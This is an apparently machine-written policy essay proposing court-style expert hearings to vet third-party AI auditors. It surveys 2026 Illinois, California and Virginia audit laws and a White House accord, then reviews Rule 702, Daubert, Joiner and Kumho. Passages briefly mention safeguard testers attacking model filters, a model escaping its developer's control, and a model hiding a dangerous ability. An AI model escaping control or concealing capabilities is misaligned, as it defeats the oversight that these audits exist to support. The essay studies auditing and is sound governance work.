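# Vetting third-party AI auditors with hearings like those courts hold for expert witnesses

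## What AI auditors do and where their assessments now count

In an AI audit, a firm or person from outside the company that builds an artificial intelligence system assesses the system or the company. The audits that most concern governments are those of frontier AI developers ("developers"), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI auditor examines a developer's models, safeguards or compliance with rules, and reports a conclusion. In 2026 Illinois required one kind of audit, California ordered its officials to write down what makes an auditor qualified, and six large technology companies promised the White House that each would hire an auditor by the end of the year.

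Somebody therefore has to decide whose assessments should count. American judges have long made a similar decision about expert witnesses. Before a jury may hear an expert's opinion, the judge decides whether the expert is qualified, used sound methods and applied them soundly. In a similar hearing for AI auditors, an auditor would have to prove its fitness before its assessment had legal or official effect. No government appears to have set up such a hearing, and nobody seems to have published a design for one, so the procedure has to be worked out from existing court rules and audit laws.

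A developer that assesses its own work has an interest in the result, which is the reason to use outside assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats third-party assessment as a set of closely related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify a model or system. Compared with purely internal review, external assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise to the search for risks.

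Supporters of compulsory AI audits often compare them with audits of company accounts. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a survey of the new laws by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, points to the big accounting firms, whose reputations depend on the accounts they sign, and to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The comparison explains what supporters want from AI audits, but the two kinds of audit differ in their standards. Financial auditors check figures against established rules, and states license accountants. For AI risk, the Transparency Coalition names only one generally recognised framework, a voluntary one that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023.

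### Three jobs under one name

People use the word "audit" for at least three jobs: testing a model, testing its safeguards, and checking whether its developer follows the rules.

Model testers set a model tasks and score the results to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* indicates which abilities worry lawmakers. It covers expert-level help in making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes, such as theft or extortion, that a model commits with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The harm from a single incident must also amount to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Testers cannot stage such an event, so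 they use substitute tasks, and the results are only useful to the extent that those tasks reflect the real danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It adds that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts agree little about which risks matter most.

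In safeguard testing, the tester acts as an attacker and tries to get past the barriers a developer has set up to keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its answers, watch for suspicious users, or secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere).

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares what a developer did with what it promised or what the law requires, by reading documents, questioning staff and tracing decisions through company records. The auditor may have no contact with the model. The developer's conduct is mainly checked against its "frontier AI framework", a set of written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. California and Illinois both require large developers to publish and follow one.

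These jobs differ widely. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help with dangerous pathogens, and to switch on a filter for any model that scores above 20 percent. A model tester works out the score. A safeguard tester tries to get forbidden answers past the filter. A compliance auditor checks that staff ran the test before release, that the score reached the people who had to see it, and that staff switched the filter on. The compliance auditor could honestly sign a clean report even if the filter leaked badly or the 20 percent threshold was carelessly chosen, because the developer promised only to run the test and switch on the filter.

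The Illinois General Assembly's statute treats these jobs separately. A developer's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. That clause covers both model testing and safeguard testing, but it does not require an outsider to test any particular model. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, and it may truthfully report that they were not involved at all. The only outside check the Act itself imposes is an annual compliance audit. Because the Act lets developers define their own risk thresholds, the auditor largely measures a company against standards the company set itself.

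An official asked to approve an AI auditor should first find out which job the auditor proposes to do. A firm with a good record of tracing decisions through company files may not know how to break a filter, and a team skilled at attacking AI systems may never have audited a company's internal controls.

### What three states have ordered

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois became the first state to mandate independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Earlier frontier laws in California and New York, and parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally leave developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois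 SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Each "large frontier developer" must retain an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that does not meet the revenue test is therefore exempt from the audits, even if its model exceeds the computing threshold.

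The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read materials on its premises or limiting note-taking. The auditor then writes a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether the developer has substantially complied. The report also describes any material deviations and the audit's method, and includes a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

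The developer chooses the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", but the Illinois General Assembly did not say to whom. So the developer initially judges whether its own auditor is competent.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two relevant bills on 9 September 2026. Public accounts of them are unreliable, so the statutes are a safer source. SB 813, whose enacted text appears on a bill-tracking page, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write application requirements, criteria for deciding which AI auditors qualify, and procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's status by 1 January 2028. An auditor that the agency accepts as having demonstrated expertise becomes an independent verification organization, or IVO. While drafting, the agency must convene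 working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it must report their findings to the legislature.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and a clause near the end of the statute explicitly rules out such a requirement. The statute contains an instruction to write audit criteria by a deadline, but no standards of its own. In a press account of the signing, however, Ramos repeated the governor's office's description of the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. The summary that GovBuddy prints above the official text is even less accurate, because it describes a new state commission on AI standards. The enacted law creates no commission, although an earlier version of the bill provided for one, which the California State Assembly discussed in a committee analysis.

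SB 813 also separates the three jobs less clearly than the Illinois Act does. It defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which is a compliance audit. It defines an IVO by its expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so, which is closer to model testing. It also classes IVOs as AI auditors, which it defines as those who conduct covered audits, yet under a later clause an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to decide whether it is designating testers, compliance auditors or both, and its criteria will differ considerably depending on the answer.

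The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee, supply information about themselves and display a registration number in their advertising. Members of the public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The Transparency Coalition's description of the two California laws as a licensing process seems too strong, because the digest mentions fees, disclosures and rules of conduct but no examination to test auditors' competence before they register.

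Virginia has so far only ordered a study of licensing for independent AI auditors. Its legislature passed HB 797 in 2026, directing the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to conduct the study and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as planned. Although Virginia is the furthest of the three states from having a real screening requirement for auditors, it may be the most likely to adopt one.

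### The White House accord and the gap in federal law

At the federal level, the demand for auditors rests on a promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to put robust internal controls in place, to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and to set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The document says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

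Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump told reporters on the same occasion that it is hard for an outsider to get into models this complex. Critics attacked the accord's reliance on self-policing and its vague language. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

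The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A Reuters story, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House statement that each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. This could mean either that the auditor monitors model safety, which would be continuous model testing, or that only the internal team does, while the auditor keeps the September task of checking the company's controls. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, follows the second reading, assigning the monitoring to the internal team and listing the duty to hire an auditor separately, with no stated task. Stan also notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is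 no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

Congress has not enacted a federal audit rule. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 had a part on independent verification, but it was issued for comment and is not binding. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse over AI legislation and the accord as a stopgap. A federal rule could also count toward compliance in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets a developer satisfy the state by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, but only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois.

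### Audits before auditors

Set out by date, the demands fall in an awkward order.

| Date | What falls due | Source and force |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Six companies each hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls | White House accord; voluntary |
| 31 January 2027 | The same companies have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | White House accord; voluntary |
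| Early 2027 | Legislators may consider a bill to license auditors | Virginia HB 797; a study only |
| 1 January 2028 | Annual compliance audits of large developers begin | Illinois SB 315; binding on developers |
| 1 January 2028 | Criteria and procedures for designating IVOs are due | California SB 813; binding on the state agency |
| 1 January 2029 | The registry is due, and unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits | California AB 1405; binding on auditors |

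The six companies are to pick their auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards that those auditors would presumably check. Illinois audits begin the same day California's criteria are due, so the first Illinois auditors may well start work before any state has found any auditor qualified.

The California Chamber of Commerce raised a version of this problem while AB 1405 was still in committee. According to Citizen Portal, a website that reports on public hearings, the Chamber's witness called the bill premature because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a registry without them would breed distrust. The Chamber speaks for businesses that might have to pay for audits, and lawmakers later amended the bill. But the gap is real, since the legislature would hardly have ordered an agency, in SB 813, to write criteria that already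 existed. The gap may not justify delaying audits, because auditors and officials can learn from early ones, provided someone can tell the good ones from the bad.

Courts ask two separate questions about doubtful expertise. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence at all. The jury or other fact-finder then decides weight, which is how much the admitted evidence should count. The same division applies to audit reports. Regulators, investors and the developer's critics can argue about how much a report proves, and California has already provided that an audit done to an identified standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it. Someone also needs to decide beforehand whether the auditor is fit to write an official report. For the audits due to begin in Illinois in January 2028, the law gives that task only to the developer,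 who pays for the audit.

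## How a court decides whether an expert may testify

A party to an American lawsuit chooses and pays its own expert, much as an Illinois developer will with its auditor, but in court the other side can object. Federal judges rule on these objections under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and was last amended in December 2023.

Judges screen experts because the rules of evidence let experts give opinions about events they never witnessed, whereas ordinary witnesses generally describe what they saw or heard. Jurors who know nothing about toxicology or tyre design may also mistake a confident opinion for a sound one.

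### From the expert's report to the appeal

In a civil case, the expert first writes and signs a report. The U.S. Court of International Trade, whose rule follows the wording of the general federal civil rule, requires a complete statement of the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert considered. The report must also include any exhibits, the expert's qualifications, publications from the past ten years, a list of cases in which the expert testified in the past four years, and the expert's fee. Some witnesses don't have to write a report. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida exempts a doctor who treated the plaintiff, because nobody hired the doctor for the lawsuit. The party must still disclose the doctor's name.

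The list of past cases lets an opponent look for earlier testimony that contradicts the new opinion. But Shook complains, in a proposal to the federal committee on civil rules, that many lists are incomplete or practically unusable because the rule does not specify which details to give about each case.

The opposing lawyers then question the expert under oath before trial, in a deposition that a court reporter transcribes. They look for missing data, steps the expert cannot explain, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. If they find a weakness, they file a motion asking the judge to exclude the opinion.

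A judge need not make any findings about an expert unless someone objects, according to *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the National Academies' science manual for federal judges. The system therefore depends on an opponent with a motive to object. In civil cases that is often a defendant, who combines a motion to exclude the expert with a request for summary judgment, a ruling that ends the case without a trial. A plaintiff who needs an expert to prove what caused an illness can lose the whole lawsuit if the judge excludes the expert.

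The judge may hold a Daubert hearing, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, in which the expert answers questions about the opinion and its basis. No rule requires a hearing, and the judge can also rule based on written arguments and transcripts, or question the expert at trial. The parties are entitled to a chance to be heard, but this can be in writing. In *Miller v. Baker Implement*, a judge excluded an expert without a hearing, and an appeals court upheld the decision because the plaintiff had already submitted affidavits, a detailed explanation of the testimony and a legal memorandum. But in *Padillas v. Stork-Gamco*, another appeals court warned that skipping the hearing may be an error when the ruling depends on disputed facts.

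One such fact might be whether the expert examined the data he or she claims to have used. The judge has to decide that, and may disbelieve the expert. But judges generally leave attacks on an expert's general honesty to the jury, along with most complaints of bias. In *Elcock v. Kmart*, an appeals court faulted a trial judge for counting an expert's past fraud against the testimony, because the fraud had nothing to do with the expert's professional work.

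The judge must then decide and put the reasons on the record. In *McClain v. Metabolife*, a judge heard two expert witnesses at length, claimed not to know enough to exclude them, and let both testify to the jury. The appeals court held that the judge had abdicated the role of gatekeeper. Other appeals courts have ruled that judges erred by excluding an expert without giving reasons, or by admitting one without making findings.

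A judge can also admit part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest. In *Tassin v. Sears*, a man injured by a power saw offered an engineer's opinions on safer designs. The judge excluded the designs whose parts the engineer had never tested or even seen, but admitted another because the engineer had done some testing and published work supported it. The judge also let the engineer testify that the saw's warnings were inadequate. In *United States v. Glynn*, the judge instead limited how strongly an expert could state a conclusion. A ballistics examiner could tell the jury only that a bullet fragment "more likely than not" came from the defendant's gun, because the examiner's method relied on subjective judgment and could not support a stronger claim.

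If the judge admits the opinion, the opponent can still challenge it in front of the jury through cross-examination and contrary evidence. The losing side can later appeal. The appeals court decides for itself whether the trial judge applied the right legal framework. It reviews the decision to admit or exclude the opinion only for abuse of discretion, which means it will uphold a reasonable ruling even if its own judges would have ruled the other way.

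### What the proponent must prove

The proponent, the party that offers the expert, has the burden of proof. It must convince the judge that the witness is qualified and that the testimony "more likely than not" meets four further conditions. The proponent does not have to show that the opinion is correct.

A witness can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and appeals courts read that list generously. In *United States v. Protho*, a Ford engineer with nearly three decades at the company qualified to identify the make, model and year of a kidnapper's vehicle from surveillance video. In *Cedar Lodge Plantation*, a trial judge rejected an environmental expert because the judge considered the expert's experience to be in industrial hazardous waste rather than sewage from apartment complexes. The appeals court disagreed because the expert had extensive experience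 with contaminants and had also worked on residential sewage.

The first further condition is that the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. Lawyers call this "fit". In *Harris v. Remington*, an expert said a rifle could have fired without anyone pulling the trigger because a bonding agent had hardened in a cold room and joined the safety to the trigger mechanism. Nobody challenged the chemistry, but the judge excluded the opinion because the rifle had not fired on other occasions when the owner took it out of the cold room and released the safety.

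The testimony must also rest on sufficient facts or data. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific*, two experts blamed a man's mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, on fibres his father had brought home from the railway on his work clothes. Neither expert knew how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work, or whether any had reached the son, so the court rejected their opinions.

The expert must have used reliable principles and methods, but they need not be the ones the judge would prefer. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola*, a pharmacologist estimated how much cocaine a driver had taken before a fatal crash. The trial judge excluded the estimate because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeals court reversed because the pharmacologist's technique had significant support in the scientific literature and a judge has no authority to pick the best of several sound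 methods.

Finally, the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. In *United States v. Machado-Erazo*, an expert gave a precise location for a defendant's phone when the technology could place it only within a general area, and the appeals court held that the judge should not have allowed that testimony. Judges can also apply this requirement too strictly. In *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch*, both sides accepted a fire investigator's qualifications and method, but the judge excluded the conclusion as speculative and contrary to eyewitness accounts. The appeals court reversed because weighing an expert's conclusion against other evidence is the jury's job.

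### Daubert and Joiner

Until 1993, many American judges applied a simpler test. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington kept out lie-detector evidence because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. A judge who applied Frye did not have to understand the science, and could decide largely by how many experts in the field accepted the method.

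The Supreme Court changed this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of earlier studies of patients. The trial judge excluded them because scientists did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the only test, and held that judges must examine for themselves whether scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. It offered five factors to help them:

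- whether anyone has tested the theory or technique, or could test it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards and controls for its use;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Some courts count four factors because they combine error rates and standards. No factor is decisive, and judges may add others. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that the decision would turn trial judges into "amateur scientists".

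In a later case, *United States v. Gissantaner*, prosecutors wanted to use STRmix, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. The program had produced a ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of the defendant's DNA being on a gun. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court went through the factors in turn and found the method reliable. Researchers had tested the program on DNA mixtures made in a laboratory, whose contributors they knew. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered it. It correctly excluded people whose DNA was not in a sample 99.1 percent of the time. A national association of forensic laboratories had published standards for such software, and the FBI and many government laboratories used it.

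When the Bendectin case went back to the lower court, the experts did much worse. The court found that they had done their research solely for the litigation, that nobody had peer-reviewed it, and that they had not explained their method. It said it had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

The next dispute was about how far an expert may reason beyond the data. The plaintiff in the U.S. Supreme Court case *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) was Robert Joiner, an electrician who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled electrical transformers. Some of the fluid contained PCBs, chemicals widely considered hazardous. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed small-cell lung cancer, and his experts testified that PCBs had helped cause it.

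The experts cited studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of concentrated PCBs. Joiner was an adult with far lower exposure, and the mice had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. The researchers who studied an Italian factory saw no grounds for linking its lung cancer deaths to exposure there. A study of a Monsanto plant found an increase in lung cancer deaths that was not statistically significant. A study of Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil did not mention PCBs. The fourth study was of people in Japan who had swallowed toxic rice oil containing many other possible carcinogens.

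Joiner's lawyers responded by defending animal studies in general. The Court replied that the issue was whether these particular studies supported these experts' opinions, not whether animal studies could ever support an opinion. A judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and need not accept an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word. AI auditors will often face this problem. For example, a tester who finds that a model fails a set of written questions about laboratory technique needs a further argument to conclude that the model could not help anyone build a biological weapon.

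Justice Stevens thought the majority was wrong to assess the studies one at a time. Scientists often combine several kinds of imperfect evidence, none of which would prove the point alone. Some appeals courts have since accepted this kind of reasoning. In *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products*, a court admitted an expert who had combined several bodies of evidence to conclude that benzene could cause one type of leukaemia. The disease was so rare that a conventional study of its causes would have been very difficult.

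In Joiner, the appeals court had reviewed the exclusion of the experts especially strictly because it thought the rules favoured admission. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in that case that appeals courts must give trial judges the same deference whether they admit or exclude an expert, even when the ruling decides the lawsuit. As a result, two judges could reach opposite conclusions about similar testimony and an appeals court could uphold both.

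### The tyre expert in Kumho

*Daubert* concerned scientists, but many experts are not scientists. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) dealt with an engineer who relied largely on experience. On 6 July 1993 a tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out, and the accident that followed killed one passenger and severely injured others. The Carmichaels sued the tyre's maker and distributor. The trial judge did not doubt the qualifications of their expert, Dennis Carlson, who had a master's degree in mechanical engineering, ten years' experience at Michelin and a record of testifying about tyre failures.

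The tyre was about five years old and had at least two badly repaired punctures. Its tread had worn from 11/32 of an inch to 3/32 in some places and to nothing in others. For its ruling, the Court assumed that the tread had separated from the body of the tyre and that this had caused the blowout. The parties disputed why the tread had separated.

Carlson reasoned by elimination. In his view, unless a driver had underinflated or overloaded a tyre, so that heat broke the bond between tread and body, a separation ordinarily meant that the tyre was defective. Such misuse would leave physical signs, and he looked for four:

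- more wear on the tyre's shoulder than at its centre;
- a groove where the tyre's inner edge had pressed too hard against the wheel;
- deterioration of the sidewalls, such as discolouration;
- marks on the rim flange, the part of the wheel that rests against the side of the tyre.

If Carlson found fewer than two of these signs, and no rarer cause seemed likely, he concluded that the tyre was defective. When he inspected the Carmichaels' tyre by sight and touch, he found some evidence of all four signs but judged each too slight to count. He dismissed the shoulder wear, for instance, because it was mainly on one side, and misuse should have worn both sides equally. He also ruled out the punctures as the cause and blamed a defect.

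The trial judge applied the Daubert factors and excluded the opinion. The Carmichaels objected that this was too rigid, and the judge agreed to reconsider. The judge then accepted that the factors were only examples and that visual inspection might be widely accepted for some purposes, but still found too little evidence that Carlson had a reliable way of interpreting what he saw. An appeals court reversed the decision, holding that Daubert applied only to science and that Carlson was relying on experience.

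The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. It held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, since no clear line divides scientific knowledge from technical or other specialised knowledge. Judges may use the Daubert factors where they reasonably measure reliability. Even a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours may have to say whether others in the trade would accept the tester's way of preparing. Experts in any field must be as rigorous in court as in their ordinary professional practice.

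Carlson's own answers had damaged his case. He claimed he could read tiny differences in tread wear, yet he could not tell whether the tyre had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. When lawyers asked how he distinguished a misused tyre from one that only looked misused, he repeatedly said that the analysis was subjective. He had formed his initial conclusions from photographs and did not see the tyre itself until the morning of his first deposition. In an earlier signed report, he had ruled out misuse only because the marks on the rim flange were normal, without mentioning any test of two signs out of four. He also said that he would ideally compare a suspicious groove with those on many similar tyres, but he had not done so.

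The Carmichaels' lawyers pointed out that other experts inspect tyres by sight and touch. The Court did not dispute that, but said the question before the trial judge was "specific, not general". The judge had to decide whether Carlson could reliably work out why this tyre had failed. Nobody had shown that other tyre experts used his test or drew such fine distinctions, or cited a paper that validated his approach. Nor had anyone argued that Carlson would have reported the same conclusion to Michelin, his old employer, on the same grounds.

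The distinction between an expert's qualifications and the reliability of their methods could also be important in AI auditing. A security firm may be excellent at breaking into company networks but have no tested way to tell whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability. A hearing that covered only the firm's qualifications would miss this problem.

### Why the rulemakers changed the wording in 2023

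In 2000 the rulemakers wrote the lessons of the three cases into Rule 702 as separate conditions on facts, methods and application. Many judges still left weak facts or poor application to the jury. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025*, Mickus (2025), a lawyer who represents defendants, describes courts that brushed aside objections on these grounds. The judges could find support in Daubert itself, where the Supreme Court had called cross-examination the proper way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence. That sentence applies to evidence that has already passed the judge's test, but some readers took it to mean that shaky evidence should be admitted.

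*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024) explains why the rule was changed. Capra, a law professor, was the reporter for the committee that drafted the amendment. The proponent already had to prove each condition on the balance of probabilities, but a judge could easily miss this because the standard appeared only in a footnote to Daubert, in an older case that the footnote cited, and in a brief passage of a long committee note. The committee therefore wrote the standard into the rule, which now requires the proponent to demonstrate "to the court" that the conditions are more likely than not met.

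The jury still decides how much weight to give an expert's opinion once the judge admits it. The committee's note on the amendment gives the example of an expert who has not read every study on a subject. If the judge finds that the expert probably read enough, the unread studies affect only the weight of the opinion.

The committee also wanted to stop experts from overstating their results. This effort began in 2016, when Eric Lander, who was helping lead a review of forensic science for the president's science advisers, called Capra to ask for stricter standards. Examiners who compared bullets or fingerprints were claiming near-certainty for methods that relied on personal judgment and had no established error rate. Capra later gave the committee a digest showing that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases.

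With Lander's help, Capra drafted a separate rule for forensic experts. It would have required the proponent to show through empirical studies that the method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate, and through an empirical demonstration of proficiency that the examiner could apply it. The committee rejected the draft because its members thought that it overlapped with Rule 702, that "forensic" was hard to define, and that other doubtful kinds of expertise deserved the same treatment. The Justice Department then opposed a general ban on overstatement, and some members feared endless arguments over single words such as "definitely".

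The committee settled for a small change, replacing the requirement that the expert "has reliably applied" the methods with a requirement that the expert's opinion "reflects a reliable application" of them. The judge therefore has to check whether the opinion itself goes further than the method allows. In its note, the committee warns forensic experts who use subjective methods against claiming absolute certainty, and advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

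Lawyers disagree about how much changed. A plaintiffs'-side article in Trial Magazine (2025) stresses that little of the text is different. Defence lawyers consider the correction more important. In *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26*, Mickus, Gray and colleagues (2026) write that "arguably" ten federal circuits now apply the rule as the committee intended. During the public consultation, plaintiffs' lawyers complained that the burden of proof was too high and that existing law presumed experts to be reliable. Capra took the complaint as evidence that the amendment was needed, because the law had never contained that presumption.

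### Frye today, and the English alternative

Rule 702 governs federal courts, and states write their own rules of evidence. Several, including Illinois and New York, still use versions of Frye. In Illinois, the party offering the expert must show that the expert's scientific method is generally accepted only when that method is novel.

Frye works best in a settled field, where a judge can learn what most practitioners accept. It would be awkward for AI audits, which have few agreed standards. A strict general-acceptance test might exclude almost every auditor with a new method. It could also be too lenient if a small circle of auditors accepted one another's methods without testing them. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Kumho that general acceptance does little to show that an expert is reliable in an unreliable discipline such as astrology.

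English criminal courts have a longer list of factors. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. Parliament did not enact one, but the judiciary's Criminal Practice Directions adopted factors based on the Commission's work. A judge may consider:

- the extent and quality of the data, and the validity of the methods used to obtain them;
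- whether the expert properly explains how safe any inference from the findings is;
- whether the opinion takes account of the precision or margin of uncertainty of any test, measurement or survey;
- whether other specialists have reviewed the material, and what they thought of it;
- how far the expert relies on material from outside his or her own field;
- how complete the expert's information was, and whether the expert considered all of it;
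- where the opinion lies in the range of expert views, and whether the expert has explained the choice;
- whether the expert followed established practice, and if not, whether there is a proper explanation.

The Daubert factors mostly concern a technique and its standing among scientists, whereas much of the English list concerns the particular opinion. That may make the English list easier to use in a new field. An AI auditor who cannot give an established error rate can still say how uncertain the result is, which records the developer withheld, and why other specialists might disagree.

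### One opinion in one case

A judge's ruling under Rule 702 covers a particular opinion in a particular lawsuit. The decision in Kumho kept Carlson's opinion about one tyre from the jury, but it did not bar him from testifying about other tyres. A ruling in his favour would not have entitled him to do so either.

Approval of a method can carry over to later cases. After an appeals court has found a program such as STRmix reliable, trial judges in the same circuit have a precedent to follow, and they can skip a special hearing when they can properly take a method's reliability for granted. But if the defense objects, the prosecutor must still show that the analyst applied the program reliably to the sample in the case.

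Allowing an expert to testify also does not license the witness or add them to a list of approved experts. Some appeals courts advise trial judges not to call a witness an "expert" in front of the jury because, according to the National Academies, they worry that jurors would take the word as the judge's endorsement. Admitting one side's expert does not discredit the other side's, because two qualified people can use reliable methods and disagree.

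If a state copied this model exactly, an AI auditor would need a new ruling for every developer and every annual audit. California's designation of an auditor, by contrast, will last until the state suspends or ends it. A hearing for each audit would cost more, but it could address the issue on which Carlson failed, whether this expert can answer this question with these methods.

The timing of the hearing would also need to change. A judge usually sees a finished report, so the judge can check whether the expert had enough facts and applied the method properly. A developer has to hire its auditor before the audit begins. A hearing at that stage could cover the auditor's qualifications and proposed methods, but somebody would have to check the facts and how the methods were applied after the auditor had written the report.

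## What studies show about courts as gatekeepers

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how American judges screen expert witnesses, but they have no direct measure of how often the judges are right. They would need many expert opinions that had already been independently shown to be sound or unsound, and lawsuits rarely provide these. Most researchers have therefore studied related questions, such as whether judges understand the Daubert factors, how often they exclude experts, or which courts defendants prefer. Forensic science is the main exception, because DNA tests later showed that some people convicted partly on forensic evidence were innocent.

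### Whether judges understand the factors

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, interviewed a stratified random sample of 400 state judges by telephone. About half worked in states that followed Daubert. According to Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, 91 percent of the judges supported the gatekeeping role. But the judges disagreed about the Supreme Court's aim in Daubert: 32 percent thought the Court meant to raise the bar for experts, 23 percent to lower it, and 36 percent to do neither.

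The judges were enthusiastic, but *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (Cheng and Yoon, 2005) describes them as having a strikingly poor understanding of error rates and of falsifiability, which is whether a test could prove a theory wrong. They found general acceptance, the old Frye test, the most useful factor. If judges mostly rely on it in practice, replacing that single test with a longer list may have changed less than it seemed to.

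A telephone interview can catch a judge unprepared, so an experiment by Kovera and McAuliff, *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000), is a useful check. Judges read descriptions of an expert's psychological research, which differed in whether the study's design supported its conclusion and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. Seventeen percent of the judges said they would admit the evidence, and neither the quality of the design nor peer review affected their decisions. At that rate, the judges would have excluded most of the sound research along with the flawed research.

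Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and rated the study with a confound lower. A confound is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. But all the judges worked from written descriptions, with no opposing lawyer to point out the flaw, so the results apply more to a judge working alone than to a contested hearing.

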